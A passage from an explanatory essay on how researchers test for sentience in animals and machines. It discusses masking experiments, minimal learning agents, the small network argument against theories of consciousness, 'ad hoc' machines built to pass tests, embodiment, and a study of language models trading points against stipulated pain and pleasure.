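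Monkeys provide the closest match so far. Dung describes an experiment by Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues in which a cue always appeared on the opposite side of a screen from the target. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, humans and rhesus monkeys learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, it slowed both species, and the humans reported not seeing it. Like humans, the monkeys seem to have two ways of processing the cue. A critic can reply that a longer cue is simply a stronger signal, so Dung recommends repeating the experiment with cues of equal length, some masked.

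### Revising the tests step by step

Bayne and colleagues extend this approach to many populations. They treat consciousness as a natural kind, a category with a shared underlying nature, like gold. Researchers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Run several tests on people who can report their experiences, and see which results agree.
2. Run them on a neighbouring group, such as infants or patients with brain injuries, and add tests designed for that group.
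3. Give more credence to tests that agree with the others and less to those that do not, including in the original group.
4. Take the revised tests to a less familiar group, and repeat.

Their model is the thermometer, which people first judged by whether it agreed with ordinary feelings of hot and cold, and later used to correct those feelings. Most of the early judgements had to be roughly right, but they did not have to be perfect.

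The comparison is encouraging, but thermometer makers could check their instruments against freezing and boiling water. Research on sentience has only one similarly reliable reference point, awake adult humans. The clear negative cases are mostly objects that cannot take the tests at all. Minimal agents could help because they can take some of the tests and almost certainly feel nothing. If a set of tests gave the six-number agent a high score, nobody should use those tests on software, even if they work well for animals.

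It is also unclear which population comes next. Bayne and colleagues note that an adult octopus might count as closer to adult humans than a newborn baby is by cognitive abilities, but further away by ancestry. And since the process starts with humans, it may miss forms of consciousness very unlike ours.

### What data are missing

Most of this programme has not been carried out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Animal Consciousness* reports that researchers can separate conscious from unconscious vision in humans and macaques, but have never transferred the techniques to other mammals such as rodents. Dung cites evidence that masking affects what rats perceive, which is a first step, and Crump and colleagues mention early work on invertebrates.

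Crump and colleagues say they have found no evidence that people can unconsciously weigh a risk of injury against a reward. But Dung says there is no direct evidence on whether human trade-offs depend on consciousness, so Crump and colleagues may have found nothing because few studies have looked.

Researchers also need to compare many species to see whether animals with one of the proposed abilities usually have the rest. Birch considers this feasible but a long-term goal. Negro and Mudrik would like a model that weights each test for each population and combines the results, but they leave building it to future work.

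### What failing a cheap test would show

A test that almost anything can pass may still be useful when an animal fails it. The table again uses invented figures and starts from a 20% probability of sentience.

| Sentient species that pass | Non-sentient species that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
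| 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 99% | 80% | 24% | 1% |

The first two tests have the same likelihood ratio for a pass, but failing the second is only weak evidence against sentience, because most sentient species fail it too. Dung seems to have tests like the second in mind when arguing that failures count for less than passes, since a sentient animal might fail because it is not clever enough or behaves too differently from humans. Passing the last test shows almost nothing, but failing it would nearly rule out sentience.

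Learned avoidance might be such a test if almost every sentient animal could learn to avoid harm. The agent shows that a very simple system can do this, so low intelligence would be a poor explanation for failing. But a behaviour that is easy to program need not have evolved in every sentient animal. For example, an animal that lives fixed to a rock might feel pain but have no use for learning which places to avoid.

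The experiment may also fail to detect place avoidance because the stimulus was not noxious to that species or the animal could not tell the two chambers apart. Bayne and colleagues advise first asking whether the test suits the animal. A study with too few animals can also miss a real effect, and a conventional statistical test cannot distinguish this from a true absence. Seth and Dienes recommend Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and so can support the conclusion that a species does not show place avoidance.

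The reviews of cephalopods, decapods and insects have so far produced no clear failures. Crump and colleagues suggest that negative results may be hard to publish, and add that a lack of failures would also be expected if the animals are sentient and the criteria are good. It would be equally expected if the criteria are easy to meet. Running the same experiments on animals that few people think are sentient, and publishing the failures, would help show which explanation is right.

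## Adding architectural requirements

One reply to the argument from minimal agents is that a behaviour is evidence of sentience only when the right kind of processing produces it. The six-number agent makes trade-offs by multiplying and subtracting, whereas a crab may make them in some richer way that has more to do with feeling. Anyone who gives this reply has to say what the right kind of processing is, precisely enough that others can check whether a crab has it. But a programmer may then be able to add that processing to the agent.

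Requiring the processing to be central rather than reflexive does not narrow things down enough. Brown and Birch point out that the brain does a great deal of central, integrative processing that nobody feels, such as the control of posture and the earliest stages of vision. They consider a trade-off stronger evidence if it has these features:

- Valence is tied to a representation of the world. The animal weighs a harm against something it represents, such as a shell, rather than just reacting to a chemical.
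- The animal combines information from several senses, over time, or both.
- The process interacts with attention and memory.
- A fast, central way of deciding takes over from slower or less central ones, and becomes more dominant as the stimulus gets more intense.

In their judgement, the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and those of nematodes have none.

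### Abilities that unaware subjects seem to lack

Mason and Lavery use behaviour to look for the right kind of processing. They exclude what spinal cords, decerebrate animals and unaware people can do, then suggest four kinds of ability that might require feeling.

The first is working memory, which they suggest partly because people with blindsight fail tasks that impose a two-second delay. But most working memory tasks use neutral stimuli such as pictures, so a fish that passed one would show at most that it consciously sees, not that it can feel pain.

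The second is learning arbitrary actions. To find out whether this requires feeling, Mason and Lavery propose giving people a lever, a button and a switch with hardly any instructions. One would deliver a reward too faint to notice, such as a tiny dose of a drug, another would deliver an unnoticed punishment, and the third would do nothing. If people came to prefer the one that delivered the reward, this kind of learning would not require felt rewards, and researchers would have to turn to more demanding kinds. For example, an animal might have to stop working for a food after eating its fill of that food, or learn a chain of actions in which a learned signal serves as the reward.

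The third is reporting an internal state by a trained response. Rats can learn to press one lever when a drug is affecting them and another when it is not. Rats that had learned to report an alcohol hangover also pressed the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily cycle. Rats trained with a drug that causes anxiety pressed the drug lever when they encountered a cat. Mason and Lavery would require more than 90% correct responses to rule out the unaware guessing found in blindsight, since unaware subjects seem to manage 60 or 70% at best. They would also penalise wrong answers and let the animal decline to answer.

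The last group consists of higher-order abilities. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, passes the mirror test, in which an animal must notice a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror. This suggests awareness of sight and movement, but it isn't evidence that the fish is aware of pain. Mason and Lavery therefore propose a version in which one kind of mark hurts and another does not. Later the experimenter would put painless copies of both on the fish's tail, where it can see them directly, and check whether it reacts differently to the copy of the painful mark.

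### Enlarging the agent

A map is the easiest part to add. Suppose the agent is at a junction where a red door leads to L and a blue door leads to R. It has visited L three times, meeting a harm of 4 each time, and now has a stored harm of 3.5 for L and 0 for R. Its map has two entries, one for where each door leads. The agent values a door by the place behind it, so it chooses the red door 3% of the time. The experimenter then swaps the two places and lets the agent look through each door, which corrects the map. The agent now chooses the red door 97% of the time, although it has never been harmed behind the blue one.

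The map describes places where the agent is not, and it can be wrong, so the agent meets the requirement for a representation of the world in a minimal form. The worm's barrier circuit has nothing comparable. The harm stored for L may or may not have valence, and we cannot assume either when testing for sentience.

Adding a second sense is less straightforward. Suppose a chamber may have striped walls, a smell of vinegar or both, and a harm of 4 occurs only when both are present. The simplest method is to store a harm for each cue and add them up, but the worm also combines two senses this way when it adds up attraction and repulsion. The method also makes wrong predictions. If the three cases are equally common, the closest fit (by squared error) predicts a harm of 1.33 for each cue alone and 2.67 for both together, so the agent would be too wary of the safe chambers and not wary enough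 of the harmful one. Storing a third number, for the combination, lets the agent predict all three cases correctly.

Adding therefore satisfies the wording of the requirement, but the third number comes closer to its intention. This solution scales poorly, however, because ten features that are either present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and the agent would have to learn about each one separately. Hermit crabs can judge unfamiliar types of shell by several features at once, which suggests that they use something more powerful than a lookup table.

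The next requirement is a memory buffer. A light flashes on the side where a harm is about to occur, and the agent has to choose a side some time after the light goes out. The buffer holds the side of the last flash, and the agent stores one harm value for the flashed side and one for the other. After three shocks on the flashed side, the agent avoids that side 97% of the time, whereas without the buffer it would choose at random. The length of the delay makes no difference, so the agent passes the kind of delay test that people with blindsight fail.

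With a longer list, the agent could pass a harder test. Mason and Lavery describe an experiment in which rats smelled four odours in different places and then had to pick which of two they had smelled first. They suggest testing instead whether an animal can pick which of two odours it smelled while in a worse state. The agent would need four entries, each with an odour, a place and a reading of its injury signal, and would compare the readings for the two odours. This record of the past gives us no reason to think that the agent relives it.

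The last of Brown and Birch's features requires an interrupt. Let c be the harm the agent is currently sensing. The interrupt sends the agent straight to the other place with probability c/(c + 4), and otherwise the agent chooses by the usual formula. The table uses the earlier trade-off test, with 6 units of food in L, 1 in R and a hunger of 1.

| Harm in L | Chooses L from memory | Stays in L while sensing the harm |
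|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 79% |
| 4 | 73% | 37% |
| 6 | 27% | 11% |

The agent accepts less harm for the same food while the harm is present. Brown and Birch suggested that bees might behave this way if pain works by seizing attention. If the interrupt also clears the memory buffer, a harm of 4 reduces the agent's score on the flashing-light task from 97% to 74%, much as pain makes people worse at remembering letters. The interrupt is central, grows with the intensity of the harm and interacts with memory, but it is "fast" only in a trivial sense, because the deliberation it replaces is only a few arithmetic operations.

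Mason and Lavery's more demanding kinds of learning require only small additions to the agent. If it has a separate hunger for each of two foods, it rarely chooses the one it has just eaten its fill of. When L and R each hold 4 units of a different food, feeding the agent its fill of the food in L lowers its chance of choosing L from 50% to 2%. Temporal-difference learning already lets a learned signal act as a punishment. If pressing a button only turns on the light, which has a stored harm of 2.75, one press gives the button a stored harm of about 1.4.

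The agent can also report whether it is injured by pressing one of two levers, which requires a stored value for each lever in each state. If the correct lever brings 6 units of food, three rewarded presses in each state are enough for it to answer correctly 99% of the time. To decline to answer, it also needs an estimate of its confidence. If a right answer is worth 4, a wrong one −4 and declining 1, an agent that is 95% confident it is injured reports the injury 93% of the time, and one that is 50% confident declines 58% of the time.

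With all these parts, the agent stores fewer than forty numbers. It cannot take the mirror test because it has no body to mark, but it meets most of the other requirements, at least as they are worded. Mason and Lavery do not yet claim that their tests are valid. They want researchers to give the same tasks to people and ask those people what they were aware of. That would show whether humans need awareness to pass, but not whether a system built differently needs it.

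### Removing parts from a trained agent

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built larger agents with parts suggested by theories of consciousness, then removed the parts. The agents moved around a simple grid and learned by imitating an expert program. One part was a global workspace, a set of four memory slots whose contents went to the rest of the agent. Another was a self-model, which summarised the agent's own internal state. The self-model stood for higher-order theories, according to which a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

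In the first experiment, the agent had to classify a faint cue and then bet on its answer. A confident bet won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong, while a low-confidence bet scored nothing. Phua trained 20 copies and tested each with and without its self-model. Accuracy hardly changed, at 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. But the agent was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 92% of the time with the self-model, and 50% of the time, which is chance, without it. Phua compares the result to blindsight.

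The result shows that two equally accurate agents can differ completely in whether they can tell when they are wrong. An experimenter who recorded only right and wrong answers would miss this difference, so Mason and Lavery have good reason to let animals decline to answer. But the wiring made the difference inevitable. The part of the agent that reported confidence received input only from the self-model, and Phua had trained it directly on whether the agent's answers were right. When that input was set to zero, it reported nearly the same confidence every time.

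The workspace experiment has a similar limitation. Agents with four workspace slots remembered two cues 99.5% of the time, those with two slots did so 28% of the time, and those with none never did. Phua had made the workspace the only route by which the cues could reach the agent's decisions, so an agent without one could not remember them.

Two other findings were less predictable. In an agent with a workspace but no self-model, workspace noise equal to only 4% of the signal cut accuracy from 100% to 75%. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 80% even at 50% noise. They did so even with the self-model switched off, so their resilience did not depend on it being active.

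The other finding comes from a complexity measure adapted from one used on patients. In humans, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a more complex response when the person is awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. In Phua's agents, adding a workspace made the response to a disturbance simpler, with a score of 0.33 compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for agents without one. A marker of consciousness that works in people may therefore change in the opposite direction in a machine.

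Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the study concerns only the availability of information. Experiments like these can show which part of a system produces a behaviour, and so which architecture a test detects, but not that the architecture involves feeling. None of the parts removed in this study had anything to do with pain or pleasure.

### The small network argument

A defender of the behavioural criteria might hope that a theory of consciousness will say which processing counts. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, argue that existing theories face the same difficulty as the behavioural criteria. For each theory they examine, they describe a tiny network that has the proposed feature but that hardly anyone would call conscious:

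- If consciousness needs only recurrence, meaning that signals feed back to where they came from, two neurons connected to each other are enough.
- If it comes from a winner-take-all competition that settles into a stable state, seven neurons are enough. Three compete, three supply their input, and one controls how closely the input must match.
- If it comes from complexity, measured by how rich a repertoire of states a closely connected group of neurons has, nine are enough. They form three groups of three with weak links between the groups. Each group settles on one of many possible states by a rapid series of majority votes.

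Global workspace theory has a version of the problem too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes a network of five neurons: two are sensory, one controls entry to the workspace, one processes what enters, and one moves a limb. The processing neuron sends its output to the limb and back to the senses. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this network comes close to meeting the theory's conditions, and that adding a few more neurons might meet them completely.

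Shevlin's *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* sets out the general argument against theories that claim some mechanism is sufficient for consciousness. If someone builds a simple system that has the mechanism but is not conscious, the theory is false. This is more damaging than the argument from minimal agents, because a marker can still be useful despite some false positives, but one counterexample refutes a claim of sufficiency. Architectural features are therefore safer as further markers than as a definition of the right kind of processing.

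### Replies and their costs

Some theorists accept that the small networks are faintly conscious. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) argues that any complete theory must imply some simplest conscious system, and that adding a minimum size just to avoid an uncomfortable result is unscientific. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) similarly argues that if bacteria and adaptive controllers bear the consequences of their own activity in the way the theory requires, they have a minimal form of experience, though not necessarily language, self-reflection or anything like human suffering.

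This is consistent, but it creates a problem for large systems. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, point out that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems. The theory then has to explain why a person seems to have only one consciousness. Integrated information theory, which Albantakis defends, addresses this with a rule that when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Doerig and colleagues find this rule too imprecise about where one system ends and the next begins. There is also an ethical problem. Shevlin notes that many people would give a system some moral status if they learned it was conscious, which is hard to accept for a robot that someone built in a weekend.

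Another reply is that no single feature is enough, but several together are. Herzog and colleagues allow for this when they describe recurrence, attention and complexity as parts of a sufficient condition that is still missing something. But if each feature is simple, a simple system may have all of them. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) requires a system to predict its inputs, bind them together, estimate future value and learn actions, all while connected to a world through sensors and actuators, yet it concludes that a small network that did all this would be conscious in a limited way. The enlarged agent illustrates a similar problem for any definition that combined Brown and Birch's features, though they do not propose one themselves.

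Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider adding a condition that they think a small model might not meet, such as being able to think, act as an agent or have a point of view. On one account, having a point of view means distinguishing changes caused by one's own actions from other changes. They say that an AI agent built on a language model could do this by keeping a list of the changes it causes. But if a list is enough for the language-model agent, it should be enough for the six-number agent, which could record whether a harm began after it moved or while it stayed put. The condition would exclude small models only if it required a richer kind of point of view, and then it might exclude the language-model agent too.

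A third option is to require a minimum amount of something, such as neurons or complexity. Requiring more neurons does not help. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think the line more capable of consciousness than three neurons. Complexity is more promising, but their nine-neuron network scores highly on one measure of it, and any threshold needs a justification beyond excluding the awkward cases. Shevlin suggests requiring general intelligence before calling a whole system conscious. That would exclude simple robots, but it might also exclude simple animals that feel pain.

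Scale is more useful as evidence than as a condition, because using it as evidence doesn't require deciding how much is enough for feeling. A crab that judges many unfamiliar shells by several features probably does not rely on a circuit of three neurons, so its behaviour rules out some of the simplest explanations.

The remaining option is to require a specific mechanism. Some theories identify consciousness with activity in loops between the thalamus and the cortex, or with a particular kind of synapse. Such a requirement excludes small artificial networks, but it might also exclude octopuses and crabs, which have no thalamus or cortex. Doerig and colleagues compare this to explaining a word processor by describing one computer that runs it. The description may be accurate, but we can't use it to work out which other machines could run the program. A theorist can respond by specifying which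 function of the thalamus matters, but if the function is described in general terms, someone may be able to build a small network that performs it.

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a causal structure instead of a brain region, so in principle it applies to any physical system. Albantakis reports that a computer does not usually have the causal structure of the system it simulates, so on this theory the agent's formulas would not make the computer running them conscious. The theory also makes behaviour a poor guide to consciousness. Doerig and colleagues point out that a network without feedback can imitate one with feedback to any degree of accuracy. According to the theory, the network without feedback has no consciousness, yet no behavioural test could tell the two apart.

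Finally, a theorist can limit the theory to explaining why some human states are conscious and others are not. The small networks are then irrelevant to the theory, but it also can't be used to judge whether crabs are conscious. Shevlin adds that if a mechanism produces consciousness in people but not in simple robots, people must have something else that the theory leaves out.

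## Adding evolutionary and biological context

Another reply is that the same behaviour can be evidence of different things depending on how it arose. The six-number agent avoids harmful places because a programmer chose formulas that make it do so. Nobody designed crabs to pass a test, and they are related to animals that certainly feel. In an essay on York University's news site YFile (2023), Birch and Kristin Andrews imagine a robot rat that behaves just like a real one and passes the same tests. They conclude that the markers of sentience in rats cannot simply be applied to the robot.

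### Machines built to pass a test

In 2023 Dung turned from animals to machines and argued that a test of consciousness can be legitimate even if a machine that is not conscious can pass it. Dung had already conceded that designers can game almost any behavioural test. For example, a few if-then rules and a brief memory are enough for trace conditioning. A test for a deep structural feature would be harder to game, but theories of consciousness differ on which feature matters. Dung therefore keeps the behavioural tests and restricts which machines may take them. Passing a test is good grounds for believing that a machine is conscious only if the machine is "natural" with respect to that test, and not ad hoc, meaning tailored to it.

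The term "ad hoc" comes from the philosophy of science, where it describes a hypothesis that someone constructs solely to fit a known observation and that nothing else supports. For example, a formula that matches the last ten recessions is impressive if an economist fixed it beforehand, but much less so if they kept adjusting it until it matched. Similarly, if someone built a machine to pass a test, its design explains the pass, and there is no need to suppose that the machine is conscious. It would pass whether or not it felt anything, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Consciousness becomes a more serious explanation if the test played no part in the design.

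Dung offers clues instead of a strict definition:

| Suggests an ad hoc machine | Suggests a natural machine |
|---|---|
| Its designers wanted it to pass the test | Its designers built it before the test existed |
| It has special-purpose features that help with the test and have no wider relevance to consciousness | Its designers were following a theory of how consciousness works |
| It trained on the test or on something very similar | Its success surprised its designers |
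| Without the pass, nobody would suspect it of being conscious | There are other reasons to think it might be conscious |

Whether a machine is ad hoc depends on how its features relate to the test, and the designers' intentions are only a clue to this. Two identical machines are therefore equally ad hoc even if their designers had different aims. A single mechanism tailored to several tests is also ad hoc, so passing many tests need not strengthen the case for sentience. Machines can be more or less natural, and a pass is stronger evidence in a more natural one.

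The six-number agent is clearly ad hoc with respect to place avoidance and trade-offs. The three-need agent designed by Solms and colleagues is only partly ad hoc, because it follows a theory of feeling. But its designers had the place preference test in mind and can work out from the design how the agent should pass, so a pass would add little support for their theory.

Dung thinks the two strongest animal tests remain usable. One is Birch's search for a cluster of abilities that masking switches off together. The other is the experiment in which brief and long cues had opposite effects on humans and monkeys. Before using either test on a machine, researchers would have to find out how strong a signal the machine needs and which masks work on it.

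They would also have to answer the objection that a longer cue is simply a stronger signal. Dung adopts Crump and Birch's suggestion to lengthen the cue gradually, note where its effect reverses, and check whether other abilities in the cluster appear at the same point. Very different tasks would be unlikely to share a threshold by coincidence. But researchers should also check, as in Birch's test, that simpler learning still works below that threshold.

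Both tests are about conscious perception. Dung accepts that researchers still need to design tests for whether machines have experiences that feel good or bad. The account therefore gives a reason to keep some tests of consciousness in the broad sense, but not to treat trade-offs or learned avoidance as good evidence of pain in a machine.

### Shared ancestry

Even if excluding ad hoc machines stops the six-number agent from counting against the criteria, a defender still needs a link between crabs and humans to treat a crab's behaviour as evidence of feeling. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, base this link on anatomy and ancestry. Researchers develop an indicator of consciousness in humans, then assume that its connection to consciousness is the same elsewhere. Similar nervous systems and common ancestors support this assumption for animals, although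 less strongly for species more distantly related to humans. The assumption lacks this support for machines, which have neither.

One example is unlimited associative learning, which Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed as a marker of consciousness. An animal with this ability can attach value to new combinations of stimuli or actions and build further learning on them. Ginsburg and Jablonka apply the marker only to evolved animals, in which they think this learning comes with a set of capacities that make consciousness possible. A machine could have this kind of learning without the other capacities.

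Browning and Veit also describe a problem that ancestry does not solve. Experiments on people compare conscious and unconscious processes in someone who is conscious, but researchers use the results to identify animals that have no experiences at all, which Browning and Veit call nonconscious. They use an analogy with death to show why the two contrasts may differ. Dead organisms decompose, but anyone who concluded that all lifeless things decompose would have to classify rocks as alive, because rocks don't. Likewise, another animal might have evolved to do without consciousness a task that people can do only consciously, so crabs could pass a test that works well in humans and still feel nothing.

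### Living bodies

In *Self-maintenance and the evidence for artificial sentience*, Hansen and Olesen (2026) consider what a behaviour does for the system that shows it. Researchers identified the markers of sentience in living things, and some of these markers help the organism maintain itself. It is unclear whether such a marker is as reliable in an artificial system that does not maintain itself. Birch wants to remain neutral on whether sentience requires life. Hansen and Olesen argue that this neutrality is compatible with taking life into account when weighing the evidence.

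The six-number agent illustrates their point. A crab that never eats will die, but the agent's hunger is a number the experimenter types in, and nothing happens to the agent if it never eats. A programmer could make hunger grow with every choice and delete the six stored numbers when it reaches 10, but the agent would still do nothing to build or repair itself. The argument is a good reason to trust markers less in machines, but it does not make them more reliable in animals, because bacteria and plants maintain themselves too.

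Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, goes further and considers it unlikely that robots will ever feel pain. Living bodies are autopoietic, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for systems that produce and maintain themselves. Each cell does this, and together the cells form an integrated whole. A robot's parts are made in a factory, and an engineer can add or remove a sensor without disturbing any such unity. Sharkey therefore calls a robot's embodiment weak and an animal's strong. To connect embodiment with feeling, Sharkey draws on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who argues that a living body's self-regulation is felt as hunger, thirst, displeasure and satisfaction.

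Sharkey also rejects the philosopher John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", according to which a robot that behaves roughly like an animal with moral status should have that status too. Scientists look for more than behaviour when they study animals. Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon injected bee venom, vinegar or harmless saline into trout, in an area with sensitive nerve tissue, and only handled other trout. The fish that received venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress, and morphine stopped this behaviour. A robot dog that yelps when someone kicks it has no nerves, and its design is enough to explain the yelp.

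In *Artificial Sentience*, Sharkey (2026) repeats the claim that sentience belongs to strongly embodied living things, and warns that keeping an open mind about machine sentience could waste effort on protecting systems that cannot suffer.

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) doubts that self-maintenance separates animals from machines. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold it together, so it falls apart without power. It detects faulty parts, orders replacements, rejects fakes and installs the good ones. If continual renewal is essential, the robot could be placed in acid and keep repairing its shell as the acid eats it away. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with standard tools.

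Sharkey could object that the robot does not make its own parts. Schwitzgebel replies that humans also depend on outside supplies, such as vitamins that their bodies cannot make, and that the robot could assemble a leg from components. The dispute depends on what self-maintenance means. If the term describes what a system does, engineers can probably build self-maintenance into a machine. If it requires living cells, the robot is excluded by definition, but this doesn't explain why cells matter to feeling.

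Requiring agents to be alive would exclude every artificial minimal agent but none of the biological ones. The nematode is alive, maintains itself and has a nervous system, yet its trade-offs depend on only a few neurons.

### Evolution and cheap circuits

Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, uses robots to argue that insects probably feel no pain, even though insects evolved. Adamo weighs the benefits of feeling pain against the extra neurons it would require, which use a lot of energy. An extra 100 neurons would enlarge a fruit fly's brain by 0.1%, and Adamo suspects that 100 would be too few, since a lobster uses about 30 just to maintain two rhythms in its gut. Relative to brain size, an additional neuron adds about a million times more to a fly's brain than to a human's. Neurons can belong to several circuits at once, which would reduce the number of extra neurons needed,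 but not to zero.

The benefit of feeling would have to be better behaviour, but robots already show much of the behaviour that people take as evidence of feeling in insects. One robot normally accepted poor food, but took only high-quality food when there were signs of a predator. A robotic rat programmed to receive a "discomfort" signal when wet learned to solve a water maze. Adamo argues that if relatively simple circuits can do this without feeling, natural selection should favour the option that needs fewer resources.

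Adamo also compares insect and human brains. In humans, activity in areas that process harm begins before the person feels pain. Feeling pain seems to require a wider network that combines sensation with emotion, memory and thought. Insects process harm in two main centres with no direct connections between them. In an article for the Entomological Society of Canada, Adamo adds that one of these centres, the mushroom bodies, has only 21 output neurons in fruit flies, while the human hippocampus has hundreds of thousands. Adamo admits that any brain will seem inadequate if the human brain is the standard, and that the two insect centres have indirect connections whose role is poorly understood.

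The argument that evolution would leave out feeling to save resources assumes that feeling needs its own neurons. If feeling is part of how some brains weigh harm, leaving it out would save nothing. A circuit that needs few resources in a robot might also need many in an animal. Multiplying two numbers takes a computer almost no time or energy, but an animal has to do it with neurons, and evolution can only modify the circuits that the animal's ancestors had.

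The argument may also count against feeling in mammals, although Adamo treats them as animals that feel pain. If a robotic rat shows that learning a maze does not require feeling, then selection should have favoured unfeeling rats as well. Extra neurons are a smaller relative burden for a rat than for a fly, but they would still be a burden without a benefit.

Even if Adamo is wrong about insects, evolution does not automatically justify the behavioural criteria. Dung treats training on a task very similar to the test as one sign that a machine is ad hoc. Natural selection has had a similar effect on animals, because those that avoided harmful places and weighed food against danger left more offspring. So we should expect many animals to pass tests of learned avoidance and trade-offs whether or not they feel anything. Selection is much less likely to have prepared monkeys for cues that last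 17 milliseconds and always appear on the wrong side, which is a good reason to prefer Dung's tests.

### Three cases

In the first case, a programmer simulates evolution instead of writing the agent's value formula. Initially, 1 agent in 1,000 subtracts harm as the six-number agent does, and the rest consider only food. L holds 6 units of food and a harm of 8, R holds 1 unit of food and no harm, and hunger is 1. All the agents have learned these amounts. Agents that ignore harm choose L 99% of the time, compared with 5% for those that subtract it. Each agent chooses once, then reproduces in proportion to 10 plus the food minus the harm of its chosen option, which gives 8 for L and 11 for R. In a large population, the agents that subtract harm are in the majority after 23 generations and make up 99% after 38.

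An agent from the last generation has an evolutionary history, but it uses the same formula as the original, so it is no more likely to feel. A history of selection is more plausibly a clue to the workings of an animal that nobody fully understands than part of what makes a state a feeling. Anyone who holds the latter view should be prepared to credit this agent with feelings. Common ancestry is a better clue than selection because crabs and humans may have inherited similar mechanisms, but the simulated agents share no ancestors with us.

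For the second case, suppose engineers copy the nematode's circuit into a robot. The robot is ad hoc if they copy only the few neurons behind the choice at the barrier because those neurons produce a trade-off. Copying the whole nervous system, including the chemicals that act outside the synapses, would avoid this problem, since the design wouldn't depend on any test. Birch and Andrews allow that markers of sentience might work for a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal's brain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch also discussed whether a simulated worm brain would be as sentient as the real one.

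If sentience depends only on how neurons interact, the complete robot is as likely to be sentient as the worm, though that likelihood may be low. Sharkey would say that the robot feels nothing, and Hansen and Olesen would have less confidence in its markers than in the worm's. Since the robot and the worm behave alike, no behavioural test could resolve the disagreement.

The third case is a general learner that passes a test it wasn't designed to pass. DQN, the program that learned to play video games, would probably learn to avoid one of two simulated chambers if it lost points there, and keep avoiding it for a while after the penalty was removed. Its designers were not thinking of tests for animal pain, so DQN is more natural than the six-number agent in this respect. But passing would be weak evidence of feeling, because such programs learn to avoid almost anything that lowers their score.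 It would be more impressive if DQN, without being trained to, reacted in opposite ways to long and brief cues, with the same threshold between them in several unrelated tasks.

### Systems that imitate human descriptions

Language models are general learners too, but they learn from text written by people, much of which describes pain and pleasure. This creates a version of the gaming problem in which the outward signs of feeling come from the training data rather than a designer. A model that reports pain may just be producing the kind of answer it learned from people. Birch makes this point in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* and concludes that we cannot infer actual pain from such a report.

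A language model can copy the signs of feeling from beings that feel. Minimal agents pose a different problem because they don't imitate anything. The six-number agent has never been exposed to a description of pain, and it avoids L only because of what it encountered there. It shows that a very simple mechanism can produce the behaviour.

The two problems also need different remedies. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed testing whether a machine understands ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences, but only if it has had no access to the internet or to much information about consciousness. Dung doubts that anyone could find the right balance, since the machine must have enough information to understand the questions but not enough to work out the expected answers. Even if it worked, restricting what a machine can read would make no difference to the six-number agent,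 because that agent does not read anything.

### The language-model trade-off study

In 2024 a team from Google, Google DeepMind and the London School of Economics, including Birch, tried to avoid relying on models' reports about themselves. For *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, the team adapted the trade-off test into a text game for nine language models. The team told each model to get as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and the model received the number of points it chose. In one experiment, the team told the model that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain. In the other, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The intensity varied from 1 to 10, or in eight verbal steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" pain or "exhilarating" pleasure. Each model played each version 50 times. In a control game without pain or pleasure, all nine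 models chose 3 every time.

Four models made at least one trade-off, meaning that most of their answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure was intense enough.

| Model | Pain, by number | Pain, in words | Pleasure, by number | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
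| GPT-4o mini | No | No | No | Yes |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but almost always preferred points to pleasure. The team suggests that training or controls intended to make models harmless may have hidden a more graded response. Some models also seemed to misunderstand the verbal scale. For example, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating".

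The team did not claim that this test could establish sentience. Even in animals, a trade-off is only one part of the evidence, and its value depends on assumptions about living, evolved bodies with nervous systems. The models combined pieces of text, not information from different senses. They might also represent how pain motivates people without being motivated by it themselves. The team concluded that the models are not sentience candidates but "investigation priorities", Birch's term for systems that fall short of that standard but pose enough risk to justify urgent research.

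The game also differed from the animal experiments in that nothing harmful happened to the models. A crab receives an electric shock, and even the six-number agent receives a harm signal that changes its stored numbers. The models received only a sentence about pain, so the game tested how they responded to a description of it.

Later work has changed the wording of the tests and examined a model's internals. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the tests to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure". This is useful because a model could have learned how people respond to those words, but it does not rule out imitation, since people also write about other things they want or fear.

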